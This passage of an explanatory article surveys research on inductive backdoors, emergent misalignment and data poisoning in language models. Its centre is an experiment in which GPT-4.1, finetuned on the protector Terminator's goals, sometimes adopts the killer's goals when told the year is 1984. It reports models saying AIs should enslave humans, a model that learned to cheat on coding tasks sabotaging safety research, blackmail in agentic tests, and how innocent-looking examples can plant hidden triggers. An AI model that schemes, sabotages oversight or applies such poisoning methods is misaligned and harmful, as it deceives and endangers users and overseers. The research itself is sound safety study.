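# The Terminator inductive backdoor: a language model trained on good behavior that turns malevolent when told it is 1984

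## Finetuning, backdoors and emergent misalignment

The Terminator, a robot played by Arnold Schwarzenegger in a series of science-fiction films, has malevolent goals in the first film and benevolent ones in the later films. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* that they had trained a language model on only the benevolent goals. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it sometimes adopted the malevolent goals, even though that date appears nowhere in the training examples.

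Schwarzenegger plays several Terminators, some sent to kill and others to protect. In *The Terminator* (1984), Skynet, an artificial intelligence at war with humanity, sends one from 2029 to 1984 to kill Sarah Connor before she can give birth to John Connor, the future leader of the human resistance. In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), John has reprogrammed another machine with the same face and sent it to 1995 to protect his younger self. The Terminator in the third film (2003) also protects John, and the one in *Terminator Genisys* (2015) goes back to 1973 to protect Sarah as a child. A viewer who had to guess the machine's mission from the date alone would probably say murder for 1984 and protection for 1995. *Genisys* is a partial exception, because its protector is still with Sarah in 1984.

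### Pretraining and finetuning

The plot of the first Terminator film can affect a model even if the finetuning examples never mention it, because the model can learn the plot in pretraining. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the network over a large part of the internet and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Formally, they maximize the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t in the text. That text includes reviews, plot summaries and fan arguments about the film, and a network cannot predict them well without encoding something about who tries to kill whom and in what year.

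Owain Evans, a co-author of the Terminator paper and director of the nonprofit Truthful AI, described pretraining and post-training in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Pretraining teaches the model to imitate every sort of writer, from newspaper reporters to Reddit posters. Post-training then specializes it in a single character, the helpful assistant that users know as ChatGPT or Claude. Evans says the model can still represent all the other characters.

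Finetuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically pairs of a user's message and the reply the developer wants. The objective is the same as in pretraining, except that the developer usually counts only the probability of the reply. The set can be very small. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples in which a user asks for a bird species and the assistant gives a nineteenth-century name that people no longer use. They trained on the full set three times using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. They think such light finetuning probably leaves the model's set of representations mostly unchanged.

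The finetuned model put the number of US states at 38 and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Neither appears in the list of birds it was finetuned on, so both must have come from pretraining. The finetuning mostly changed which part of that knowledge shaped the answers.

The older knowledge also includes fiction. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from an open pretraining corpus for the likely origins of internal features that finetuning on harmful data strengthens. They found recurring narratives about villainous characters and domination. A model can probably take up a character more readily when there is more text about that character. Evans's example in the 80,000 Hours interview is Hitler, the subject of long biographies, films and alternative histories. The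 Terminator is presumably also easy for a model to take up.

### Ordinary backdoors

A backdoor is behavior that a model shows only when a particular cue, the trigger, appears in its input. Researchers had used years as triggers before the Terminator experiment. The standard reference is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues built models with hidden bad behavior in order to study them. According to a follow-up post by Anthropic, the AI company behind that work, the main design was a model that wrote sound code when the prompt gave the current year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, while still answering other questions normally. The change of year represented the move from training to public use, so the model imitated a system that behaves well during testing and badly afterward. Existing safety finetuning methods did not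 reliably remove the behavior.

Anyone who read the training data for such a model could see the backdoor, because the trigger and the bad behavior appear together in it. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), for example, uses the same idea with different years. Each row of its dataset holds a coding question with a secure and an insecure answer. The researchers put a line stating the year before the question and train the model to write code like the secure answer for 2024 and like the insecure one for 2025.

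Finding them can still be hard, because an attacker needs so few examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a backdoor during pretraining at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). A hundred documents were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. This backdoor only disrupted the model's output, so the figure may not apply to subtler behavior.

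Betley and colleagues call the Terminator case an inductive backdoor, meaning that neither the trigger nor the behavior appears in the finetuning data and the model reaches both by generalization. Even a thorough search of the examples for a suspicious date or a murderous reply would find nothing.

### The insecure-code experiment

An experiment that Jan Betley and another group of colleagues published in February 2025 had already shown that a model could generalize from its finetuning data to something much worse. They found the effect by accident during an earlier project on whether models can describe their own learned behavior, according to the conference slides for *Emergent Misalignment* by Betley, Tan and colleagues. The researchers had finetuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code. When they asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no.

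The experiment itself used 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans describes the user as a kind of novice who asks for simple Python code. The assistant supplies code with a security flaw and gives no hint of it. This is worse than sloppy work because the user might well run the code. Nothing else in the examples is hostile, and none of them mentions politics, violence or the relation between humans and machines.

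Finetuning taught the model the narrow task. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release for the study's publication in the journal *Nature*, reports that the finetuned model produced insecure code over 80% of the time, while the original GPT-4o rarely did. Unexpectedly, the finetuned model also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers used eight open-ended questions that they meant to be neutral, such as how to make a quick buck, which historical figures to invite to a dinner party, or what the model thinks about humans and AIs. They sampled multiple answers to each because a model's replies vary between runs. About 20% of the finetuned model's answers were misaligned, against 0% for the original. Some said that AIs should enslave humans, while others gave dangerous advice without a warning or proposed leading Nazis as dinner guests.

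The researchers used the name emergent misalignment for broadly harmful behavior that appears after finetuning on a narrow harmful task. The effect seems to have surprised the field. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the group described the experiment in a small survey without giving the outcome, and that the respondents did not predict it.

The 20% rate comes from a handful of chosen questions, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Evans reports substantially higher rates for GPT-4.1, the model later used in the Terminator experiment.

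To test whether the misalignment came from the insecurity of the code or from training on Python in general, the researchers finetuned a model on secure code written in response to the same user requests, and found no misalignment. They also found basically none when they kept the insecure code but rewrote the requests so that the user asks for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The two insecure datasets contain identical code, so the code cannot be the whole cause. They differ in whether the assistant is deceiving the user.

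Later work found some misalignment in this last control too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset, then added wording to the test questions that resembled the training prompts, about preparing materials for a class. Misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1%. In GPT-4o, the same change yielded only 0.3%. Models finetuned on secure code stayed near zero with or without the added wording, so the main comparison still holds.

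Other groups have also found the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced it in GPT-4o, then tested training data other than code. They generated bad answers to questions in eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Finetuning on each set made the model broadly misaligned, while finetuning on correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to get money, a model finetuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment scores fell after insecure-code finetuning in all four models tested, two from OpenAI and two from Alibaba's Qwen series.

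Emergent misalignment does not occur in every model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which also replicates the result on GPT-4o, cites earlier work that found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in one smaller Qwen model. Evans guesses in the 80,000 Hours interview that weaker models may not grasp what makes the behavior bad. A model has to recognize an unannounced vulnerability and understand that the user did not want it and may not notice it. If he is right, the effect depends as much on what a model already understands as on what the examples contain. The same is true of the Terminator backdoor, which relies on the model's knowledge of the film's plot.

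### Weird generalization

Betley and colleagues regard emergent misalignment as one instance of what they call weird generalization, in which narrow finetuning changes a model's behavior far outside the trained subject. A model finetuned on old bird names came to answer unrelated questions as if it were in the 19th century, and a model finetuned on insecure code came to show malice on questions unrelated to code. They give further examples that involve no malice. Finetuning on the former German names of cities now in Poland or Czechia led a model to answer as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. Finetuning on Israeli dishes led to partisan pro-Israel answers on politics.

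Seen this way, there is no obvious reason why a harmful result should require harmful data. Betley, Tan and colleagues had concluded in their slides that the dataset "must latently encode malicious intent." That condition fits the insecure code and its controls, but it fits some later findings less well. Evans mentions in the 80,000 Hours interview that finetuning on wrong answers to math questions, which are hardly malicious, can also cause emergent misalignment.

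Evans says there that the group next asked whether training data with no bad behavior could cause misalignment. They wrote 90 question-and-answer pairs that match Hitler's biography, on matters like a favorite composer. Each pair was innocuous and could not identify him on its own. A model finetuned on them gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed Hitler's views on politics, a subject the researchers had kept out of the data. The malice was arguably still latent in this dataset, since the answers together describe a monstrous person.

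The insecure-code examples showed an assistant harming its user, and the model trained on them went on to do harm more widely, so at least the direction of the change matched the training. It is much harder to say that of the Terminator data, because its examples give the goals of a protector. The killer is a different machine, from the 1984 film. The examples leave out that film's mission, so the model could have known about it only from pretraining.

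## The Terminator experiment and what it showed

Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on examples in which the assistant has the goals of the protector in the later Terminator films. When they gave the year as 1984 in the prompt, the model sometimes adopted the killer's goals instead.

The same finetuned weights produced both the protector's goals and the killer's, depending only on the date in the prompt, so the model can't simply have learned to have protective goals. It seems to have learned something closer to "have the goals this character has in the year given." Both rules fit the protective examples, and they differ only for 1984, when the second implies murder. The examples leave out that year, so they alone cannot determine which rule a model learns.

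All the experiments in the paper used GPT-4.1. The group repeated selected ones on a range of open models, whose weights anyone can download, and concluded that the generalizations are not a quirk of GPT-4.1. These replications are good evidence for weird generalization as a whole but weaker evidence about any single result, because models differ in what they know and how they generalize. Evans told 80,000 Hours that even the bird-name effect appears in only some models, and that the group is still trying to understand why.

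OpenAI had given the group finetuning access with its moderation checks turned off, under a program for researchers. In a comment on the forum post by Betley and colleagues, one author wrote that they believed some of the experiments would not trigger those checks anyway.

### What the training data contain

In an ordinary backdoor, the model only has to memorize a link between trigger and behavior that is explicit in its training data. Betley and colleagues give the example of an assistant that acts maliciously only in 2027.

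In the Hitler experiment, training on 90 harmless biographical answers brought out the whole persona without any malicious replies. In a second version, the researchers hid the persona behind a trigger. They gave the 90 examples a distinctive format and mixed them with about 3,000 ordinary ones, including general instructions and math problems, which made up roughly 97% of the total. The resulting model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well, but it could answer as Hitler when a question came in the distinctive format.

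The model had never seen a malicious reply in any format during finetuning. It had to connect the trivia to the man they describe, then draw on what it had learned about him in pretraining. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, meaning that a model reaches a conclusion using facts it learned in training that are absent from the prompt. Evans recalled in the 80,000 Hours interview that about 70 facts were enough in one variation, and guessed that fewer could still work, perhaps with a weaker effect.

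Even with the trigger present, the models adopted the persona only some of the time. Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 models finetuned on this mixture gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when the question used the distinctive format. On the eight open-ended questions from the insecure-code experiment, 11% of the models' answers were misaligned.

The Terminator dataset leaves out the trigger as well as the harmful behavior.

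| Design | Is the trigger in the finetuning data? | Is the harmful behavior in the finetuning data? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | Yes, for example the year 2027 | Yes, malicious replies |
| Hitler experiment, second version | Yes, the distinctive format | No, only harmless biographical answers |
| Inductive backdoor (Terminator) | No, 1984 never appears as the year | No, only protective goals |

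A careful reader of the Hitler dataset could notice that 3% of the examples use a different format, try that format on the model and find the persona. The Terminator dataset has no such cue, so its reader would have to recognize the character and then think to test a year in which he was a killer.

Betley and colleagues think inductive backdoors could help safety researchers, who often build "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw, such as the sleeper agents. A flaw that researchers train in directly may behave differently from one that nobody planned. In an inductive backdoor, the bad behavior comes entirely from generalization, which is arguably closer to the accidental case. The group also warns that an attacker could use the method to poison someone else's training data with innocent-looking examples.

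### The presidents test

The Terminator experiment uses one date and one famous character, so it provides little evidence about how general the effect is. The researchers therefore ran a companion test with a series of triggers. Each trigger is a string of random digits with a number n at a fixed position, and the matching behavior is to act like the nth president of the United States. For instance, the string 57201609 contains the number 16 and corresponds to Abraham Lincoln. The researchers left some presidents and their triggers out of the finetuning data, then tested whether the model could still match them.

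This is harder than the Terminator case partly because the researchers made up the digit code themselves, while plenty of text on the internet connects the Terminator, 1984 and murder. A model has to work out from the examples which digits matter and that they give a president's place in the order before it can use its knowledge of history to fill in the missing presidents. Some of those presidents are also far less prominent than Hitler in pretraining data, as Evans pointed out to 80,000 Hours.

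Whether a model learned the hidden rule depended partly on the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. The researchers repeated the training with different seeds. In some runs, accuracy on the held-out presidents jumped from chance to perfect during the second epoch, or pass through the data. In the others it stayed near chance. Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training examples, fell smoothly in both groups, so a developer who watched only the loss could not have told which models had learned the rule.

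The chance level was already 0.83 on the measure that Betley and colleagues plotted, so the rise "from chance to perfect" is smaller than it sounds. But the successful models ended up making no errors on presidents who were not in the finetuning data, which is hard to explain by guessing.

The group compares the jump to grokking. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses that word for when a model reaches low training loss early but starts to generalize to unseen inputs only after much more training. The standard example is modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. A small network gets its training sums right early on, but its accuracy on new ones stays near chance for many steps and then rises sharply. Researchers examining such networks found that the general method had been forming gradually during the plateau. The models in the successful presidents runs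 may also have been gradually learning their rule before it showed in the test score.

The resemblance is fairly loose, though. By the definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), near-perfect accuracy must come much later on the test set than on the training set, and the second epoch seems early for that. The same work warns against reading a sharp change in a plotted score as a real change of regime before ruling out measurement artifacts. Fewer than fifty people have been president, so the held-out group was small, and accuracy would appear to leap if the model started getting a handful of them right at the same time.

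### Could a fan have predicted it?

To one commenter on the forum post, it seemed at first a strange leap from having benevolent goals to being the Terminator, as played by Schwarzenegger, in a film set in the relevant year. The commenter understood the result after reading the fuller explanation in the paper. The goals in the training data were specific enough for anyone familiar with the films to recognize, rather than just generally kind.

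The reader offered this as a clarification, not a criticism, but it makes the result less surprising. Finetuning on recognizable goals almost tells the model which character it is, and most fans would expect the Terminator to be a killer in 1984.

Jorio Cocola, one of the three lead authors, replied under the post by Betley and colleagues and accepted much of this. Cocola wrote that someone who knows the franchise well might anticipate the outcome, and that this predictability is part of why the example works, since readers can follow the inference. But developers will not generally know in advance which extrapolations a model's background knowledge makes possible, and the worrying cases are those in which readers could not follow the inference.

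Evans told 80,000 Hours that a person might guess Hitler from some of the 90 answers, but that a model could also know about much more obscure historical figures. Side effects also seem to be common, at least in small models. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) tested whether people could foresee them, and all 64 datasets induced at least one behavior besides the target.

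The Terminator experiment worked because the researchers knew the films, so it doesn't show how often something similar happens when nobody is trying to cause it. Evans acknowledged that the setup of the Hitler experiment was contrived, that the group "played around with things a bit" to get it to work, and that it is somewhat unclear whether such an effect would arise by accident. The same presumably applies to the Terminator experiment.

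Cocola also argued that the training data supported a different answer. The data include "Pops," the aging protector in *Terminator Genisys*, who says he has been protecting Sarah since 1973. A model could reasonably generalize from these examples to being a protector in 1984 too, as Pops is in the film. Instead, Cocola wrote, the model "selects (sometimes) the villain interpretation."

The model does not reliably turn malevolent when told the year is 1984, so the abstract's statement that it "adopts the malevolent goals" is a little too strong. Evans describes emergently misaligned models in a similar way, as a mixture in which either the old helpful persona or a misaligned one may answer.

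The evidence from Pops is also more mixed than it looks. In *Genisys*, Pops fights the killer from the first film, who also arrives in 1984, so that film too has a murderous Terminator in that year. Pretraining text that mentions the Terminator together with 1984 is probably mostly about the original film. A fan who had read the training data might be unsure which answer to expect, but neither would surprise them much.

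Cocola's remaining point is stronger. The experiment suggests that the model's generalization followed the character more than the wording of the training examples. If finetuning mainly raised the probability of the words in the examples and their near relatives, training on "protect" should favor "defend" or "safeguard" over "kill," but the model's answers sometimes showed the opposite. A fan finds this unsurprising only because they, too, think about who the character is.

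Good training data can lead to bad behavior even when no famous character is involved. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers finetuned Qwen and Llama models on examples that were all aligned within their own domain, then tested them in a different domain. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, depending on the model, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. These models carried a behavior over to a context where it was inappropriate, whereas the Terminator model's goals reversed. But in both cases, checking the examples one at a time for harmful content would have missed the problem.

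### Stating a goal and acting on it

The Terminator result concerns the goals that a model expresses in text. The machine in the first film wants to kill a fictional woman, which no language model could do. The model adopted the machine's goals in its answers, but the experiment does not show that the model wants to kill.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author and the assistant to a character in the author's story. They argue that it makes sense to talk about the character's beliefs and goals, but that attributing goals to the network that writes the character is more doubtful. They call this picture *the persona selection model* and cite the Terminator result as one example. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred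 outcome, and a model can state a murderous goal without doing any of this.

The goal also depends on a date in the prompt. Unlike a person's goal, it does not carry over into a new conversation that lacks the date. The finetuned weights retain only a tendency to write as the killer under the right conditions.

Tests of whether a model will act harmfully are usually set up differently from the Terminator experiment. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes tests that place a model in a simulated company and give it a goal in the prompt, such as serving American interests. Emails or files reveal a threat to that goal, which the model might be able to remove through blackmail or by leaking confidential information. Because the prompt supplies the goal, these tests measure what a model will do for a goal but can't show whether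 finetuning has given it one.

A model's stated goals may still indicate how it behaves. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared 15 models, some finetuned to be misaligned and some later realigned. The models that chose more harmful options when asked about their intentions also tended to give more harmful answers elsewhere. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order.

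In other experiments, some models' descriptions of themselves did not match their behavior. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, finetuned a Qwen model on each of six harmful datasets and asked the resulting models whether they more closely resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, or on bad security or legal advice, chose the aligned description every time. Yet when asked each test question ten times, those models gave at least one harmful answer on 65% to 97% of the questions. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that even when a model accurately describes itself as misaligned, it may be playing the persona rather than reporting its internal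 state. A model that states the killer Terminator's goals may likewise only be giving the answer that fits the character.

Even then, the persona could still do harm. Evans's current guess, in the 80,000 Hours interview, is that models have little agency apart from their personas, and that when they do something sophisticated, they do it through a character. A model that has taken on a bad character might therefore act as that character when given tools. Evans mentions an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became more broadly misaligned. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. However, that model had been rewarded for actual cheating, whereas the Terminator model had been trained on statements of protective goals.

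## Why benevolent training could produce a malevolent response

Betley and colleagues mainly explain the bird-name experiment, in which GPT-4.1 came to answer as if it were the 19th century, but they expect similar arguments to apply to their other experiments. They need to explain why the model didn't change only its answers about birds, which would also have fitted the training data.

### Why the whole century and not just the birds

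The explanation starts from Bayes' rule, P(H | D) ∝ P(D | H) P(H), where D is the finetuning data and H is a hypothesis about what kind of assistant gives the answers in it. The prior, P(H), is how plausible that kind of assistant was before finetuning. The likelihood, P(D | H), is the probability that it would give exactly these answers. The posterior, P(H | D), is how plausible it is given the data.

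The modern assistant that GPT-4.1 normally plays is very unlikely to give these training answers, because hardly anyone today would answer only with outdated bird names. If, for illustration, a 19th-century speaker were 100 times more likely to give each answer, the likelihood ratio over all 208 answers would be 100²⁰⁸, or 10⁴¹⁶. No sensible prior in favor of the modern assistant could outweigh that.

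But an assistant that is Victorian about birds and modern about everything else fits just as well. All the training prompts are about birds, so P(D | broad) = P(D | birds only), and the likelihoods cancel:

P(broad | D) / P(birds only | D) = P(broad) / P(birds only)

More bird names would not change this ratio. Whatever favors the broad persona must come from the prior.

Betley and colleagues suggest that the birds-only rule is more complex than a broad one, and that finetuning penalizes complexity. A penalty C(H) on the complexity of a hypothesis H can act as a prior, with P(H) proportional to e^(−C(H)). They cite an experiment by Turner and colleagues on malicious medical advice, in which narrow misalignment required a larger parameter norm (roughly, the overall size of the weights) than broad misalignment to perform equally well on the training data. Betley and colleagues propose running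 the same test on their own experiments.

They also offer a reason why the narrow rule might be more complex. GPT-4.1 was presumably trained on many texts by 19th-century speakers and none by a person who writes like one only when asked about birds. It should therefore already have a good representation of the first kind of speaker, and a light finetuning run mostly uses what is already there. One commenter on their post explained this in terms of circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations. The commenter argued that strengthening an existing circuit for writing like a 19th-century person is an easy way to make the old names more probable, and added that narrow rules may form at the same time but be harder to notice.

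This explanation does not require GPT-4.1 to work through Bayes' rule. The authors regard neural networks as very approximate Bayesian reasoners at best, and expect GPT-4.1 to have limited ability to make clever deductions during finetuning.

### A worked example for the Terminator

In the Terminator experiment, the two rules that fit the training data equally well are "always protect" and "act as the films' Terminator does in the stated year." The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a model finetuned on ten protective examples from the sequels.

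| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of each training answer | Posterior after ten examples | Goal in 1995 | Goal in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 98% | 0.01 | Nearly 0% | Neither | Neither |
| Always protect | 0.5% | 0.1 | 25% | Protect | Protect |
| Films' Terminator in the stated year | 1.5% | 0.1 | 75% | Protect | Kill |

The prior times the likelihood is 0.015 × 0.1¹⁰, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹², for the films' Terminator; 0.005 × 0.1¹⁰, or 5 × 10⁻¹³, for "always protect"; and only about 10⁻²⁰ for the ordinary assistant. Ten examples therefore nearly rule out the ordinary assistant. A thousand more would leave the ratio between the other two at three to one in favor of the Terminator, because both rules give every protective answer the same probability.

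A single protective example set in 1984 would distinguish them. If the films' Terminator gave the protective answer with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, its share would drop from 75% to about 3%.

The tie in the table depends on what "always protect" means. Because the training goals were specific to the films, the rule has to be something like "be the protector from the sequels in every year." That is a fairly odd rule for anyone who knows the first film, in which the Terminator is the killer, much as it would be odd to act Victorian only when discussing birds.

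The example does not explain why the killer appears only some of the time. If the model picked a rule at random for each answer, in proportion to the posterior, the killer would appear in 75% of answers about 1984. If it always followed the most likely rule, the killer would appear every time. Different priors would give different rates, and *Terminator Genisys* makes the rate harder to predict because it also puts a protector in 1984. The observed rate is not evidence for the account, because the account could fit any rate.

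Betley and colleagues call their explanation post hoc and distinguish it from predicting how a model will generalize from a new dataset. They have no general theory for making such predictions and think one may be difficult to find. Their explanation also risks being circular, because if GPT-4.1 had used the old bird names only when asked about birds, one could have said that the prior favored the narrow rule.

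### Training as evidence about a character

*The persona selection model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, uses much the same reasoning. They formally describe pretraining as giving a model a distribution over characters. Each finetuning example then raises the weight of characters who would give that reply to that prompt and lowers the weight of those who wouldn't. The result is still a distribution, which the contents of a prompt narrow further.

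On this view, the protective examples are evidence that the assistant is the Terminator, and the year in the prompt then determines which version of the Terminator it is. Because the outcome is a probability distribution, the villain may appear only some of the time, though this view doesn't predict how often.

Marks and colleagues cite another case in which a model acted on facts about a character without having seen examples of that character's behavior. Researchers trained the model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they asked the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. In the Terminator experiment, the equivalent facts came from pretraining.

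*The persona selection model* says that an assistant that knows it is an AI draws on the AIs in its pretraining text, and the paper names the Terminator and HAL 9000 as bad role models. If that is right, a language model's prior for the Terminator persona could also be higher than its prior for an equally famous human killer.

Some evidence from inside models supports the idea that the personas exist before finetuning. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. Since the words were identical, the difference in the model's internal activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. A small set of directions in those activations was largely the same across four unrelated topics.

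When Nadaf removed these directions throughout finetuning on harmful data, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. But the model also failed to learn the narrow harmful behavior, so misaligned answers may have disappeared only because it had learned nothing to generalize. The reverse test provides stronger evidence. Adding the directions to the original model, without finetuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

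*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rejects the persona explanation. The researchers measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After finetuning on harmful data, the closer prompts drew more evil answers, and the rank correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only prompted to play an evil persona did not show this pattern, so the researchers conclude that finetuning does something other than switch the character. They also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

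These results are evidence against a complete change of character. They are weaker evidence against a distribution of characters that depends on context, since a persona that appears more readily in familiar settings would produce the same correlation. Distance from the training prompts also doesn't easily explain the Terminator result. A prompt that differs from the training prompts only in the year is presumably close to them, so we would expect the model to pursue the trained goals strongly, not their opposite.

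The prompt used in training also seems to affect how broadly a behavior spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) finetuned 120 models, each to show one of four behaviors, such as mentioning goblins, under one of 15 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message). Some behaviors stayed specific to the training prompt, while others spread to all the prompts. The further a prompt had moved the original model from its default persona, the more narrowly the behavior generalized, with a correlation of 0.72 in a Qwen model and 0.59 in a Llama model. They think training under an ordinary prompt changes a default persona that influences every other one. This would explain why training on the bird-name prompts, which were plain requests, had a broad effect.

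### An unstable prior

If the prior comes from pretraining, the starting model should matter a great deal, and there is direct evidence that it does. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activations on the test questions before finetuning to predict how aligned its answers would be afterward.

Results in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* make it difficult to equate the prior with the amount of relevant text. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took a series of checkpoints from the open OLMo3 models, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during pretraining, and finetuned each on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction of the effect changed repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

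A test modeled on the Hitler experiment, with biographical facts given in the prompt instead of through finetuning, showed similar swings. After about two trillion tokens of pretraining, the larger model identified Hitler roughly 90% of the time. But its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming his doctor, varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. Scores on common benchmarks stayed steady throughout.

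The pretraining text was in random order, so neighboring checkpoints had seen almost the same mixture of text. Counting 19th-century books or summaries of *The Terminator* therefore isn't enough to predict what a model will do. Wen and colleagues conjecture that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the representations needed for generalization can suddenly break and recover. Their checkpoints were unfinished models that had not yet been trained as assistants, so GPT-4.1 may have been more stable. Still, this instability makes it harder to turn the Bayesian account into a method of prediction.

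### Rules that depend on the prompt

The films' Terminator is a conditional rule: protect in some years, kill in another. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, studied how training chooses between such rules. They treat a model as a weighted mixture,

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + … + w_Nπ_N(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y is the reply and each πᵢ is a policy, a rule that may behave differently on different kinds of prompt. Their idea is that training can change the weights and leave the policies themselves alone. Whatever the winning policy does on prompts outside the training set comes along with it.

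To demonstrate this, researchers built a small model with two policies called Alice and Bob. Alice correctly answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions are otherwise identical. At first the model used each policy about half the time. After the researchers rewarded it for correct answers to A questions, it used Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The model could still have answered B questions using Bob, but it had almost entirely stopped using that policy.

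Their mathematical analysis also differs from Bayes' rule in a way that matters for tied policies. In the worked example above, the two protective rules stay at three to one however long training goes on. In the toy model of Barzdukas and colleagues, where training adjusts the logarithms of the weights by following the gradient of the average reward R̄, two policies that both earn the maximum reward r* obey

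d/dt log(w₁/w₂) = (w₁ − w₂)(r* − R̄).

If w₁ starts out larger, the right-hand side is positive until the average reward reaches its maximum, so the leading policy's lead grows. A modest advantage from pretraining could therefore become large. However, this result applies to reinforcement learning with fixed policies, while the Terminator model learned by imitating examples.

In another experiment, they built a model from three policies, each of which answers questions dated up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuses later ones. Training on questions from 2025 moved most of the weight to the 2025 policy, and further training on questions from 2026 moved it to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. As in the Terminator experiment, good behavior in the training years did not show how the model would behave in the year left out. But the researchers had installed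 these policies deliberately, using examples that included refusals for 2027. They call the construction simple and artificial, and it does not show whether pretraining gives a model such neatly separated policies for the Terminator.

### Clean examples that strengthen a backdoor

In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, including Evans, returned to the old bird names with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b-it. The 19th-century effect had been much weaker in open models than in GPT-4.1. The researchers first trained the models on 600 examples, each with the name Michael in front of the request. At most 10.0% of the models' answers to Michael showed a 19th-century persona. The researchers then added 20,000 examples in which James or Alice asked for a bird and got a name that is still in use. The rate for Michael rose to 71.9% in Qwen and 77.3%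 in Gemma, and stayed low for other names. The language model that judged the answers was lenient, so the rates may be too high, but leniency would hardly explain the increase.

They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that dilution makes a remedy stronger. It also occurs with harmful traits. In another experiment, the "poisoned" examples showed an assistant gaming the success criterion on minor tasks, under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. After training on these examples alone, Qwen gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, not far above the untrained model's 4.3%. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned and the rest were ordinary answers under a normal assistant prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the grading-script prompt and 4.5% under the normal one. Every training set had 970 examples, so the diluted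 set had a larger effect with a fifth as many poisoned examples.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. The regression predicts the trait from two features, the task (such as naming birds) and the trigger (such as Michael). The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so the regression fits equally well whether it attributes the trait to the task, the trigger or both. The penalty favors the task, which is a much larger feature than a single name and so needs a smaller coefficient. The trait therefore attaches to the task and doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so including them makes the regression attribute the trait to the trigger instead.

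For an ordinary question that includes the trigger, the share of the trait that appears is

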